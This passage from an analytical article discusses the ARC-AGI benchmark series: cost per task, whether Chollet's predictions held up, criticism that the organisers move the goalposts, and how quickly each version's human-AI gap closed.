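This is probably true, but the comparison can't establish it. The competition entries used far smaller models and a different hidden set of puzzles, so cost is only one of several differences. Spending per task doesn't explain the frontier gains. An earlier version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1% at $77.16 per task in 2025, and since then the score has nearly doubled while the cost has fallen by more than four-fifths. The investment may have gone into training instead, including training on puzzles of this kind, but Google hasn't published enough for outsiders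 to tell.

Practice on similar puzzles matters more than price on Chollet's measure, because only the practice counts against a system. NVARC is open to the same objection, since it also relied on a very large set of synthetic puzzles.

Money is a poor unit for comparing machines with people. ARC Prize calculated that its human testers for ARC-AGI-3 earned about $12.78 per game before bonuses, while the energy their brains used would have cost 0.067 cents as electricity. An AI could cost less than a person by the first measure and thousands of times more by the second.

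### Who was right about ARC

Chollet was right that enlarging pretrained models would not solve the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. According to the survey, systems succeeded on them when developers moved from massive pretraining toward using compute while solving each task. Every system above 70% adapted itself to the individual puzzle through further training, a changing prompt or a search, which raised scores by roughly 20 to 30 points compared with systems that stayed fixed.

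The rest of his hypothesis, that different architectures would be needed, has much less support, although the survey describes the breakthrough as consistent with it. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the systems that improved most are large neural networks from the same families as before, with new training methods and more computation per answer. If "architecture" means only the model's own design, most of the known changes were not architectural. Someone who uses the word for the whole system, including its search procedure, will conclude from the same history that the hypothesis was right.

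Chollet's specific forecast was more accurate. After o3's result in December 2024, he expected the model to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with heavy computation, and it scored far lower. Neither the forecast nor the early scores showed how long the new puzzles would stay hard for later models.

ARC Prize has openly revised one prediction. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, it expected that even an AI able to finish a game would need many more moves than a person, so efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. It now reports an almost all-or-nothing pattern, in which leading models either fail to grasp a game or play it with about human efficiency. Six months before Astra cleared the benchmark, the March survey had listed goal inference and hypothesis-driven exploration among the abilities that current architectures largely lacked.

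### Moving the goalposts

Every time a system approaches the top score, ARC Prize introduces a harder test and declines to call the system AGI. Critics see this as moving the goalposts. The reply is that the series' stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and that it was never meant to mark the point where AGI is reached. Once a version no longer shows a gap, a new one is needed to find what remains.

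The dates are evidence against the charge that ARC Prize raises its standard only after systems meet it. Chollet announced ARC-AGI-2 in 2022, when the best score on the first version was still below 20%, and the preview of ARC-AGI-3 appeared in July 2025, when ARC-AGI-2 was far from solved. Before anyone achieved a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, the organizers had also cautioned about what one would prove.

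The claim that each version isolates something specific is more convincing for ARC-AGI-2 than for ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and background knowledge of the first version and mainly increased the number of steps, so a model that passed the first and failed the second probably had trouble combining operations. ARC-AGI-3 added exploration, memory, unknown goals and long-range planning all at once. A low score could come from any of these, and part of the early failure came from a harness that discarded the model's reasoning.

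Launch scores also reflect a selection effect. If designers look for puzzles that are easy for people and hard for current AI, scores will be low at launch however close to general the AI is, so they are very weak evidence of the distance to AGI. How long the gap lasts is more informative. It lasted about 61 months on ARC-AGI-1, until o3; 16 months on ARC-AGI-2, until a score above 90%; and about six months on ARC-AGI-3, until Astra's near-perfect score with its maker's memory features. Those endpoints are not equivalent, and companies put more effort into the later versions, so the figures shouldn't be extrapolated. They do suggest that such gaps are becoming harder to maintain.

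In December 2024, Chollet said that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This rule makes the ARC-AGI series fair in principle, because the tests stop changing once nobody can devise such tasks. It is also somewhat harsh on any single component, which could close one gap completely and still leave any number of others open.

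As another safeguard, Sarma and colleagues recommend stating in advance what would change one's mind. They suggest that people who expect AGI to be far off should revise their assumptions if AI systems can complete weeks-long software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Researchers could do the same for a component by naming the tests on which they expect it to help and the model size at which they expect the benefit to disappear.

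ARC Prize is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves, and ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to require new ideas. These plans will test its reply to the critics, because most people rarely invent anything. If ordinary people also fail the new tasks, a low score will no longer show a gap between AI and ordinary human intelligence, and the critics will have a much better case.
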